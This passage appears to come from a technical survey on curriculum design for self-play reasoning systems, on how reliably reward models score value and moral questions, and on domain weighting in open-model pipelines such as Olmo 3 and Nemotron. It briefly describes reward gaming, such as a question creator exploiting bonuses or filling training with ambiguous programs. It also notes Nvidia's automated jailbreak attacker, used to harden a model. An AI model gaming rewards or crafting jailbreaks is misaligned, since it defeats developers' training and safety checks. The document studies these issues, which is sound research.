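A memory bank pushes the creator away from old questions but does not direct it towards any particular neglected topic. Prism, which Mishra (2026) introduced in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, steers it towards neglected topics. Before training, Prism computes embeddings for about 12,500 problems from a standard mathematics collection and sorts them into 128 clusters, which roughly correspond to topics such as a branch of geometry or number theory. It then assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and gives a bonus to questions in rarely visited clusters. Visit counts carry over between rounds, but older visits gradually lose weight.

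Mishra compared the questions written by an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, R-Zero's creator and Prism's creator.

| | Base model | R-Zero | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active clusters, out of 128 | 89 | 65 | 107 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Share of questions in the ten largest clusters | 61.2% | 79.5% | 42.4% |
| Equivalent number of equally used clusters | 31 | 13 | 56 |

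The Gini coefficient is 0 if all clusters hold the same number of questions and close to 1 if one cluster holds nearly all of them. The last row converts the distribution's entropy, a measure of evenness, into a number of clusters. R-Zero's training narrowed coverage compared with the untrained model. Its largest cluster held 951 questions, more than a third of the total, and almost all of them asked for the smallest exponent that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

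#### What the bonus can and cannot do

Prism's reward for a question is

$$g(p)\,\Bigl(1 + 5\,e^{-n/\bar n}\Bigr), \qquad g(p) = 1 - \frac{|p-0.75|}{0.4}\ \text{ for } 0.5 \le p \le 0.9$$

and g(p) is zero for any other p. Here p is the question's solvability, estimated by the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, n is the visit count of the question's cluster, and n̄ is the average count over all clusters. The factor g(p) acts as a gate that only questions of moderate difficulty can pass.

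| Solvability | Unvisited cluster | Averagely visited cluster | Cluster with five times the average visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 6.00 | 2.84 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rarity can matter more than difficulty for questions inside the band. A question at 50% in an unvisited cluster earns more than twice as much as an ideal question in a crowded one. Mishra gave no reward to questions outside the band, however rare, so that the creator couldn't collect the bonus by writing trivial or unsolvable questions in obscure areas.

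Under the same design, a coverage bonus multiplied by a score can't bring in questions from a domain whose score fails the gate. Suppose the map included clusters for ethical questions. Like R-Zero's filter, the gate would reject questions that drew unanimous answers and questions that drew ten different essays. If the solver answered every ethical question in one of these ways, the ethical clusters would stay empty, and the creator would never receive the bonus for filling them, even though it would stay at its maximum.

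Using a judge model instead of agreement would not necessarily help. The lenient judge in the earlier calculation passed 97% of answers to a moral question, which is outside the band. An erratic judge would cause the opposite problem. If it gave the wrong verdict 30% of the time, a moral question that the solver always answered well would pass 70% of the time and earn the creator 5.25 in an unvisited cluster. That is nearly twice what the creator would earn for an ideal algebra question in an averagely visited cluster, even though the solver had nothing to learn from the moral question.

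Adding the bonus to the score instead of multiplying the two would reward questions from rare domains even when they score low, but it would also reward malformed and trivial ones. R-Quest has the same limitation as Prism because its novelty check multiplies a reward based on agreement. Mishra likens Prism to MAP-Elites, an archive method, but Prism does not reserve a place for any cluster.

#### How strong the evidence for Prism is

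The effect on coverage is large, but Mishra measured it with the same embedding model and clusters that determined the bonus. A creator could spread its questions across these clusters even if a mathematician would find them less varied, and Mishra recommends checking with independent measures. GPT-4o's counts of repeats in the R-Diverse experiments are better evidence in this respect, because neither the creator's reward nor the penalty depended on GPT-4o.

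The effect on accuracy is less certain. Prism beat R-Zero on all seven benchmarks, averaging 52.5 against 49.9. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a new run under matched conditions, but five of the seven are the same, to two decimal places, as the scores Li and colleagues report for R-Zero. Mishra's R-Zero scores may be older published figures, in which case the two methods did not train under the same conditions.

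In a separate test on 500 mathematics problems, adding only the bonus to R-Zero raised accuracy from 79.60% to 80.46%, a difference of about four problems. Prism's other change is to start each round's creator from the latest solver instead of the previous creator. That change alone lowered accuracy to 79.12%, while the two together raised it to 81.02%. Accuracy also varied with the weight of the bonus, which is 5 in the formula above. It was 78.32% with a weight of 1 and 78.80% with a weight of 8, both lower than R-Zero without the bonus. Differences this small and irregular could be due to chance.

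All these runs used one small model and covered only mathematics. The map also would not show the loss of value questions, because it has no cluster for them and would assign any moral dilemma to the nearest mathematical topic.

Other experiments suggest that greater variety doesn't reliably produce a better solver. Dineen and colleagues made R-Zero's creator vary its questions by blocking a random part of its vocabulary in every batch. Blocking 25% raised an 8-billion-parameter solver's average score from 39.4 to 43.8 but lowered a 4-billion-parameter solver's from 38.3 to 36.5. Blocking 15% raised the smaller solver's score to 39.3. These are averages over three runs. In the R-Quest experiments, a stricter novelty check made the questions more varied and the solver slightly worse, perhaps because it excluded harder versions of familiar problems.

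### Other ways to steer the creator

A developer can also set the mix of topics instead of leaving it to the creator. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to use software tools, a program draws each task's domain from preset weights before the creator writes the task, so a domain's share of the written tasks doesn't depend on its scores. But a filter then keeps only tasks on which the solver's answers consistently agree with the creator's reference answer. Acikgoz and colleagues choose the final training set to preserve a mix of domains, but only from tasks that pass the filter. A preset share for ethics would need to apply after filtering as well as before.

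Another option is to choose questions by the mistakes they expose. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a separate language model to compare answers that differ from the majority answer against one that matches it, and to record where the reasoning first differs. The creator then writes questions aimed at the most frequent causes of error. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 68.3%, compared with 60.6% for R-Zero. The method stops targeting a cause directly once the solver's answers to such questions mostly agree. Wei and colleagues note that this measures consistency, not correctness. A solver that always gave careless ethical advice would therefore appear to have mastered the problem.

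Removing the gate altogether is risky. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the output of Python programs, and admitted a program to training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With this gate, accuracy rose from 14% to at least 67%, even when the solver's reward came only from agreement among its answers. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the reward came from the program's actual output, because the creator filled the training set with programs whose output was ambiguous. Open moral questions could not pass a gate that requires a single fixed output.

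Pu and colleagues also let a growing fraction of failing programs through. When they let 40% through, the solver's accuracy on the task it was training for fell to 0.4%, but its average over a wider mix of tasks was 32.9%, slightly higher than at the start. A developer who watched only the wider average would have missed the drop.

Value domains would therefore need a gate that tests something other than whether answers agree. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains that without checkable answers, a creator can't reliably estimate what the solver is ready to learn, so difficulty is a poor candidate. The guide in the Lean experiments is more promising, because a model can judge whether a question is clear and relevant without knowing its best answer. However, Bailey and colleagues multiplied the guide's score by a reward based on the solver's success rate, so a clear and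 important question that the solver always seemed to answer correctly would give the creator no reward.

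## Measurements of how well scorers judge value questions

Reward models aren't generally worse at judging value-related answers than mathematical ones. On two benchmarks that compare domains, they recognise a safe answer more reliably than a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Scores for mathematics are more reliable mainly when a program checks the answer. But safety benchmarks mostly test how scorers rank refusals of harmful requests, which takes much less judgement than advising on a moral dilemma. Studies of rewording, inherited preferences and human disagreement come closer to testing moral judgement and give more reason for concern.

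### Safety and mathematics

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 scorers on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations with chatbots. In most domains, a scorer rates four answers to each prompt and passes if the correct one gets the highest score, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The table gives percentages for the five scorers with the best averages in the paper.

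| Scorer | Safety | Mathematics | Factuality | Precise instructions | Average of six domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 91.3 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B | 90.7 | 71.6 | 84.6 | 48.8 | 80.5 |
| PGRM | 92.9 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 50.6 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 79.5 |

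Of the 21 leading scorers the paper lists, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on mathematics than on safety. However, each safety prompt comes with one refusal and three answers that comply, so a scorer that simply rated refusals highest would do well. Malik and colleagues also took a conservative approach to cases where users might disagree about what a model should do. Six answers to the question about hiding a father's car keys could all be harmless and still differ greatly in wisdom, and this benchmark doesn't test whether a scorer can detect those differences.

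Accuracy is also a poor guide to what a regret estimate will do. In the noise model used earlier, *a* is the fraction of a real difference in quality that reaches the score, and *s* is the standard deviation of the noise. If two answers differ in quality by *d*, the scorer ranks them correctly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\,d}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Accuracy therefore depends on the ratio of *a* to *s*, while the regret estimate grows with both. Take the noisy and compressed ethics cases from the earlier calculation, and two answers half a unit apart in quality. The noisy scorer ranks them correctly 64% of the time and the compressing scorer 76%. A leaderboard would prefer the compressing scorer, yet a regret-driven creator would value its prompts at only an eighth as much.

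RM-Bench tests reward models on paired answers, and in its hard split the worse answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that one reward model chose the better answer on this split in 17.8% of mathematics pairs, 29.2% of coding pairs and 30.5% of chat pairs. Its accuracy was 96.7% on requests that a model should refuse and 79.6% on safety-related requests that a model should answer. Accuracy far below 50% suggests a bias, because noise or compression alone would leave it at chance or above.

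An adjustment meant to reduce this bias raised the hard-split figure for mathematics to 30.5% and for chat to 55.0%. But on the easy split, accuracy on safety-related requests that deserve an answer fell from 96.2% to 71.3%. These figures come from a single training run, but they suggest that developers should check a correction separately in each domain.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) found that a reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some correct answers scored below incorrect answers to the same problem.

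Eva used a reward model for every prompt, with no program to check the mathematics, so its mathematics scores weren't necessarily more reliable than its scores for ethical questions. If they were noisy, the noise could have widened the gaps between scores and led it to favour mathematics prompts, which would partly explain its shift towards mathematics and coding.

### Rewording the prompt or the answers

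A scorer can rank answers correctly on a clean benchmark and still react to changes that should make no difference. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models for this on RM-Bench. They used the logistic function to convert the score difference between the better and worse answers into a confidence between 0 and 1. They then changed the prompt or the answers and measured how far the confidence fell for each pair. To test whether the average fall was larger than chance would produce, they compared it with averages computed after randomly flipping the signs of the individual changes in confidence.

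Five of the ten changes altered the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five altered the answers, for example by replacing words with synonyms, translating the text or adding Markdown formatting. Zang and colleagues count 21 of the 26 models as failing on chat prompts. Changes to the answers did more damage than changes to the prompt. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and synonyms lowered that of 20. Confidence fell much more in chat and safety than in mathematics and coding, where it held steady.

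This is the clearest support for the idea that scores are less reliable in subjective domains, but a score can be steady without being accurate. If a reward model gives right and wrong solutions almost the same score, a change in wording can't lower its confidence by much. Given the results above, this may explain some of the apparent robustness in mathematics.

The reported effect size also combines two terms of the noise model, because it divides the average fall in confidence by the standard deviation of the falls. A general fall is compression, meaning the better answer's lead has shrunk, while variation from pair to pair is closer to noise. A small effect can therefore mean either that little changed or that the scores changed erratically.

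*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) defines two measurements that would isolate the noise in a judge's scores. The first is the variance when the judge grades exactly the same text repeatedly. The second is the variance across versions of an answer that differ in wording, order or placement of evidence but not in meaning. If the second is larger, changes in presentation cause more error than rerunning the judge, and rescoring the same text would miss most of that error.

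The fragility matters for training. Zang and colleagues trained chat models with ten of the reward models, once on clean data and once on data with similar disturbances. After training on the disturbed data, chat models tended to have lower win rates if their reward models had higher measured risk (a correlation of −0.88). The team didn't repeat this experiment on moral questions.

### Subjective writing

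Creative writing, like ethics, has no answer key. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared scorers on 1,800 pairs of texts in English or Chinese, matched for correctness and length. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, so the benchmark leaves out much of the real disagreement.

Four conventional reward models, which output a score directly, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, and judge models without special training agreed 53.9% of the time. Two of the English rows in the results are identical except for one figure, which may be a copying error, but leaving both out raises the reward models' average only to 54.7%. Scores with agreement this low carry almost no information about the quality being judged, though accuracy alone can't show whether noise or compression is the cause.

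The paper's abstract gives 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning first, but that figure is for one model in English. The three models of this kind average about 65% across both languages.

Other studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. *LitBench* (2025) found that written reasoning made reward models less accurate on creative writing, while training on examples of such writing made them more accurate than untrained judges. In *UniCreative* (2026), a judge trained to compare creative texts agreed with human preferences 80.7% of the time, against 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training can therefore improve scoring even in a domain without an answer key. Training on many comparisons of moral advice might also improve a judge, if people agreed often enough to provide consistent labels.

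### Inherited preferences

A reward model starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's preferences. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models trained for the same purpose ranked the answers very differently. Some also gave very low scores to references to certain identity groups, perhaps as a side effect of training against harmful content.

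Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced part of these differences to the base model. They used 54 versions of the prompt and a psychological word list that separates agency, such as success and freedom, from communion, such as love and friendship. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which favoured communion words. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

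To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from both base models on identical comparisons. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed with training, but closing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. Two existing models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, although their training method may have helped preserve the base models' preferences. Most of these tests used one-word answers, so the effect on a page of moral advice is less certain.

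In the noise model, such a preference is a stable error that depends on a feature of the answers, rather than noise or compression. If the six answers about the car keys differed in how much they stressed the father's independence, the regret estimate would include the resulting score gap as if it were a difference in quality.

The solver may also share the bias. Malik and colleagues advise developers to build the reward model from the same family as the model they are training, because performance can otherwise fall considerably. A solver and scorer from the same family might both favour independence. The solver's answers would then tend to match the scorer's preference and receive similar scores, so the creator would estimate little gain from the question.

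#### Steering a scorer towards stated values

Giving the scorer a description of the user's values could counteract its own preferences. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with six reward models and judge models in *EVALUESTEER*. They wrote pairs of answers that differed in values, style or both, and built user profiles from a worldwide survey of values. A full profile contained roughly 200 statements about values and four about style. The best scorer chose the answer that matched the user about 75% of the time with a full profile, compared with 42% without one.

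Accuracy exceeded 99% when the scorer received only the relevant statements, partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged correctly under those conditions. Even so, the drop to 75% shows that scorers have trouble finding the relevant values in a long description.

Without a profile, all six scorers leaned towards secular answers, such as those that gave God little importance. When the user's preferred values and preferred style pointed to different answers, the scorers favoured the answer in the preferred style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. Differences in values therefore affected the score less than differences in style, which is a form of compression. With such a scorer, a regret estimate for a moral question could mostly measure how much the solver's style varied.

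### When people disagree

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose the preferable action in 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.32 to 0.36, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one set of decisions, any two of them agreed in 65–68% of cases. If each dilemma had two options, all three agreed on only about half the dilemmas, so even a scorer that always followed the majority would have disagreed with one person on the other half.

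In a study of self-driving-car dilemmas, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found agreement of kappa 0.46 among nine people. Separate reward models, each built from a conversation with one person about their values, predicted people's choices 65% of the time, compared with 53% for a baseline system. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some apparent noise in pooled ratings is consistent disagreement between individuals.

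The noise model has no term for this, because it assumes that each answer has one true quality. Pooling the ratings can turn disagreement into something that looks like compression. Reward models usually learn to make the difference between two scores equal to the log-odds that people prefer one answer to the other:

$$r_1 - r_2 = \log\frac{P(\text{1 preferred})}{1-P(\text{1 preferred})}$$

If 95% of people prefer the first of two answers, a reward model should score it 2.94 higher than the second. If 60% do, the difference should be only 0.41, about a seventh as large. A regret-driven creator could therefore drop contested moral questions even if the reward model predicted the public's preferences perfectly.

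That would still be a loss if the solver could learn to handle the disagreement better. People who disagree about whether to hide the keys might agree that an answer explaining the choice fairly is better than a flat instruction. People also seem to agree more on narrower questions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, kappa rose to 0.92 when the three people judged what would benefit the person described in the dilemma. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people identifying the values expressed in 240 texts reached 0.81 on a related kappa measure for two raters.

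Two answers can also reach the same verdict through different reasoning. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) recorded people's and models' judgements and the moral principles they gave for them. It used the majority verdict for comparison but did not treat it as moral truth. A scorer that checked only the verdict would give a careful argument and a careless one the same score if both reached the same conclusion.

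### A reward that treats doubt as failure

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* shows how reward design can add to these problems. Its moral-reasoning reward, described earlier, is +2.5 if the judge's probability of "yes, this meets the criteria" is at least 73%, −1.0 (a violation) if it is at most 38%, and −0.5 in between. An uncertain verdict therefore scores only 0.5 points more than a violation and 3 points less than a confident "yes".

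The solver writes three answers to each prompt. The table applies the rule to three invented sets of probabilities.

| Judge's probability of "yes" for each answer | Rewards | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 72%, 74% | −0.5, −0.5, 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 75%, 90%, 99% | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| 5%, 25%, 60% | −1.0, −1.0, −0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, a difference of two percentage points between the second and third answers produces almost the widest possible gap, so small fluctuations near that threshold would add a lot of noise to the reward. In the second row, the judge's confidence is much higher for one answer than another, but both get the same reward, so the same judge and rule can also compress differences between answers.

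A penalty for doubt may make sense when a developer wants to discourage potentially harmful answers. The paper doesn't use this reward to choose prompts, and it would be poorly suited to that purpose. A creator could avoid the jumps by using the judge's log-odds directly, or it could send uncertain cases to human raters.

### What rubrics and panels can improve

A rubric replaces one broad verdict with several narrower ones, and people appear to agree more on narrow questions. Most rubric rewards add up the points for each criterion an answer meets. Suppose a rubric for the car-keys question awards one point each for considering the father's wishes, protecting other road users, suggesting a driving assessment and avoiding deceit. An answer that meets only the first two criteria gets the same total as one that meets only the last two, even if the two answers are very different.

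*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from educational testing to break ties between answers that meet the same number of criteria. A network estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The reward is the level of overall quality that best explains the full pattern of passes and failures. In one comparison, taking difficulty into account separated 83.3% of tied pairs of medical answers and 39.3% of tied pairs in science.

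Training with this reward raised the share of criteria met by an average of 1.7 percentage points across four datasets, compared with adding up points. When Yazdani and colleagues used only the half of the criteria that were most informative for the current answers, the result stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary training with the full rubric. Each condition had only one training run. Better rubrics could increase *a* for value questions by detecting differences that a single verdict misses, and using fewer criteria would leave room to score more answers.

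The method assumes that a better answer overall is more likely to meet every criterion. This is plausible for medical facts but less so for moral advice. An answer that gives more weight to the father's independence may give less to the safety of other drivers. A rubric can check whether an answer mentions both, but its weights will reflect someone's view of how much each should count, and people may disagree about that.

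Panels of judges average out errors that the judges don't share, although by the earlier calculations, nine similar judges provide only about two independent votes. For value questions, a panel could combine models from different families, so that a Llama-based scorer's preference for agency partly offsets a Gemma-based scorer's preference for communion. Averaging couldn't remove the secular lean that all six scorers in *EVALUESTEER* shared. Those scorers differed on abortion and homosexuality, so averaging them would produce a more moderate score, but not necessarily one that reflected the views of the people using the model.

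### The spread of scores on one prompt

A regret estimate depends on how widely the scores for a single prompt vary, which accuracy benchmarks don't report. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Poolwise*. They divided the variation in scores into differences between answers to the same prompt and differences between prompts. On HelpSteer, a collection of prompts with human ratings of helpfulness, differences between prompts accounted for 45–65% of the variation in the scores of 18 scorers, compared with 26% for the human ratings.

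Eva's best-minus-worst estimate ignores score differences between prompts, but these differences affect J-Zero's creator, whose reward falls as a task's average score rises. On HelpSteer, the average scores for prompts correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human ratings, so they contained some real information. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted a typical score for each prompt and selected the highest-scoring 30% of answers, the selected answers were less helpful by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Correcting J-Zero's scores for differences between domains could similarly discard useful information along with the error.

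Two recent judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also rated each answer ten times. Even after each judge's ratings were averaged, one judge tied 27% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt and the other tied 36%. Averages of ten whole-number ratings would rarely tie so often if the ratings varied much from run to run. These judges therefore seem to have little run-to-run noise but considerable compression, which more averaging would not fix. Some of the ties may be correct, since human raters also gave many answers equal ratings.

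Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report these results by dataset, not separately for ethical or social questions. Yazdani and colleagues also examine how rewards vary within prompts, but their subjects include medicine and science, not moral judgement. Researchers could start with HelpSteer, which has four rated answers for most prompts. They could label the prompts by domain and compare the spread of model scores with the spread of human ratings within each domain. If the model scores were unusually close together on value questions but the human ratings were not, that would be direct evidence of the compression that could make a regret-driven curriculum neglect those questions. However, HelpSteer has only one rater per answer, so the comparison would need enough prompts to average out individual raters' errors, and measuring disagreement would require new ratings from several people.

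## Domain shares in synthetic-data and reinforcement-learning pipelines

Developers of well-documented open models set each domain's share by hand rather than by a regret estimate. Some hold the shares fixed throughout reinforcement learning, which works as a domain floor. But value questions rarely have their own share. They are scattered across categories such as general chat and safety, so a developer could lose most of them without changing any published percentage.

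### What the training sets contain

*Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), both from the Allen Institute for AI, list the prompts used in each training stage. A model first learns to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trains by direct preference optimization (DPO) and finally by reinforcement learning. The table shows the prompt counts as rounded percentages for Tülu 3 and for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model. Where the counts differ by model size, the percentages are for the 7-billion-parameter version.

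| | Tülu 3, imitation | Tülu 3, DPO | Olmo 3, imitation | Olmo 3, DPO | Olmo 3, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36 | 8 | 38 | 10 | 29 |
| Coding | 15 | 3 | 30 | 12 | 22 |
| General chat | 12 | 37 | 4 | 38 | 20 |
| Checkable instructions | 3 | 20 | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Safety | 12 | 15 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Science, languages and other | 22 | 16 | 9 | 24 | 0 |
| Value questions | no category | no category | no category | no category | no category |

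Checkable instructions set constraints that a program can verify, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. Tülu 3 also had a reinforcement-learning stage that used only tasks with verifiable outcomes.

These figures include some value questions that are not counted separately. A third of Olmo 3's chat prompts for reinforcement learning come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that includes political debates. Those 7,129 prompts make up 6.8% of all prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage. If one in ten of them raised a value question, those questions would make up about 0.7% of the stage.

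*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists 2,000 safety examples for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 1.5 million in mathematics. By *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the number of safety examples had grown to about 135,000, but two-thirds of those are translations of the other third, so the range of situations grew much less than the count.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes about 350,000 reinforcement-learning tasks with verifiable rewards, including 135,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly on science, and 121,000 mathematics problems. None of the task types covers safety, which was trained in a separate stage with a reward model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) added two safety environments, bringing the total to 21. One discourages the model from refusing harmless requests, and the other trains it to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its safety training. To find harder jailbreaks,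 Nvidia had an automatic attacker repeatedly modify prompts against an early version of the model and kept those that often succeeded. The attacker resembles a creator rewarded for the solver's failures, but it works within one domain, so it can't shift from safety to mathematics.

Nvidia does have one collection devoted to moral questions, which *Nemotron 3 Ultra* used in pretraining. It consists of multiple-choice questions built from two earlier datasets of everyday situations, social norms and actions, with reasoning written by another language model. Each question has one correct answer, so a program can score it. That suits cases where most people share the norm. The question about hiding a father's car keys would be much easier if the model only had to pick from a list. Nvidia reports that its legal data raised scores on a set of legal tasks from 64.6% to 74.7%, but gives no such figure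 for the moral scenarios.

### How developers set the shares

Of the 23.3 million prompts in the pool behind Tülu 3, 22 million came from a single mathematics collection. A random sample would have been 95% mathematics and 0.5% safety. The developers instead built a separate mix for each skill to see how well a model could do on it, combined the mixes, and then added or removed datasets to improve the skills that lagged. Safety prompts made up 12% of the final training set.

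Developers can notice that a skill is lagging only if they measure it. Tülu 3's developers tested a set of core skills throughout, which included safety but not moral advice. The same limit applies to Olmo 3, whose developers tested datasets by training small models on 100,000 reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 from one other category. They included some of every dataset they tested because nearly all improved at least one benchmark. They included safety data partly for an unrelated benefit, since adding it raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 33.0. A collection of moral advice might have similar side benefits, but someone would have to propose testing it.

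Reinforcement learning required too much compute for such thorough comparisons. Olmo 3's developers used roughly equal amounts of data from each domain, with slightly more mathematics and checkable instructions because those had seemed most effective in separate runs.

#### A domain floor in practice

*Nemotron 3 Nano* keeps the ratio between domains fixed in every batch and uses difficulty only to choose tasks within each domain. The developers first measured how often the model solved each task and removed those it always solved. Within each domain, they then sampled tasks around a target success rate that fell steadily during training, so the tasks became harder. In a comparison with the same domain ratios, this curriculum produced stable progress across domains, while random sampling favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning the harder ones well.

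A regret-driven curriculum could use the same arrangement by ranking each prompt only against others from its own domain. Compressed scores would then barely reduce a domain's share, because they would shrink the regret estimates of all its prompts together. This would protect the domain better than eva's replay of original prompts, which in the earlier calculation left a compressed domain with about a fifth of its starting share. Noise would still distort the creator's choice of value questions.

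#### Equal numbers of prompts, unequal influence

A domain can keep its share of prompts and still have little influence on the model. J-Zero mostly avoids this by rescaling the scores for each prompt. Because rescaling gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, Olmo 3's version of the algorithm leaves it out and sets each answer's reward to its score minus the average for the prompt.

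In the invented example of six answers to a coding prompt and six to the question about the car keys, the best coding answer scores 0.27 above the average for its prompt, and the best ethical answer scores 0.027 above. Under Olmo 3's rule, the ethical prompt would have a tenth of the coding prompt's effect on the model. In a batch split equally between the two kinds of prompt, ethics would have about a tenth of coding's influence.

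Olmo 3 also discards any prompt whose answers all receive the same reward, and draws replacements until the batch is full. If value questions made up 10% of the prompts, and a judge scored all answers identically on half of them but never on other prompts, value questions would make up only 5.3% of the prompts that reached training. A floor on a domain's share would therefore have to apply after this filter, and developers might need to restore the rescaling for domains whose scores are close together.

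### What filters removed

None of the papers on these pipelines reports a difficulty filter that eliminated a value domain. The nearest case involves domains where answers can be checked exactly. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a Llama base model on six kinds of reasoning task, but it produced no correct answers in several of them. Every reward in those domains was zero, which left no training signal, so they switched to a version already trained to follow instructions. A filter that kept only tasks with both correct and incorrect answers would have dropped those domains completely, even though a slightly better solver could learn from them.

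Filters can also make rare problem types rarer within a domain. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) compared ways of choosing from about 17,000 mathematics problems. One common method, dynamic sampling, keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch that the model has answered both rightly and wrongly. It gave the strongest training signal, but the resulting model did poorly on Chinese mathematics tests and on a science test. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this is because the implementation skips surplus problems once a batch is full, and can therefore pass over unusual types more often. Choosing by difficulty alone did better on the less represented tests, although it still gave disproportionate effort to common types.

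McKenzie and colleagues' own method sorts problems into a tree, using the model's internal representations, and chooses a branch before it chooses a problem. This increased exposure to rare types with almost no loss of training signal. The model did well on the science test but worse than others on several mathematics tests, and no method was best on every test. They propose that some of the training went into skills that the available tests barely measure. This is their interpretation of the scores, but the same thing could easily happen with value questions, and a developer who kept them in the curriculum might see no gain on any benchmark in use.

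Quality filters for chat data are more directly relevant to value questions. For part of its chat data, *Olmo 3* compared the wording of eight sample answers with a reference answer and removed prompts whose average overlap was below 0.1 or above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower limit was meant to remove noisy and overly difficult prompts, but it could also remove an open question with many good answers that differ from the reference. The developers also limited role-play. Among 57,819 chat prompts, one fictional character appeared 1,284 times and five other names more than 400 times each. The filter kept at most ten prompts for each name, which capped a common type of prompt but did not guarantee any domain a minimum share.

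Other filters target political values on purpose. *Nemotron 3 Nano* removes every example that matches patterns such as "our nation/party" or "our values", because some of the models used to write sample answers inserted nationalistic narratives or sided with political entities. *Olmo 3* likewise excludes examples whose reasoning reflects Chinese political values. There is good reason to keep a model from absorbing another model's politics, but a search for set phrases can't distinguish promoting a view from discussing it. It might also remove advice to an interfaith couple who ask how to "raise our children with our values".

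### DoReMi and the value of a reference model

In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues calculated domain shares for pretraining data instead of setting them by hand. The calculation uses loss, which is high when a model predicts the next word badly. A small reference model first trains on the default mix. A second small model then trains on the same data while DoReMi raises the weight of domains where the second model's loss most exceeds the reference model's. The average weights over that run become the mix for a much larger model.

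The subtraction matters because some text is inherently unpredictable. A model's loss in a domain has two parts, the unpredictability of the text itself, H, and the model's own shortfall, g. Subtracting the reference model's loss cancels the first part:

$$(H + g_{\text{new}}) - (H + g_{\text{ref}}) = g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{ref}}$$

Suppose the new model and the reference model both have a loss of 6.0 on lists of random serial numbers, while on moral arguments the new model has a loss of 3.3 and the reference model 2.9. The excess loss is zero for the serial numbers and 0.4 for the moral arguments, so DoReMi would give more weight to the moral arguments. Ranking the domains by loss alone would favor the serial numbers, which no model can learn to predict.

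DoReMi reweighted the Pile, a public collection of 22 text sources, raising general web pages from 11.2% to 60.6% of the mix and cutting medical research papers from 10.7% to 0.5%. Philosophy papers rose from 0.27% to 2.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix matched the accuracy of one trained on the default mix in 2.6 times fewer steps. It also predicted text better in every domain, including those whose share fell.

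Excess loss resembles regret, with the reference model used in place of the best possible policy. The reference model has the same weakness as PAIRED's second agent. If it had seen few moral arguments and also had a loss of 3.3, the excess loss would be zero, and there would appear to be nothing left to learn from the domain.

For scored answers, a developer could similarly subtract the solver's average score across a whole value domain from a reference model's average. As with learning progress, averaging about 1,000 answers from each model would remove most of the noise but none of the compression. The method would therefore prevent a value domain from being chosen because of noise, but could still rank the domain too low.

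### Bandits that choose between domains

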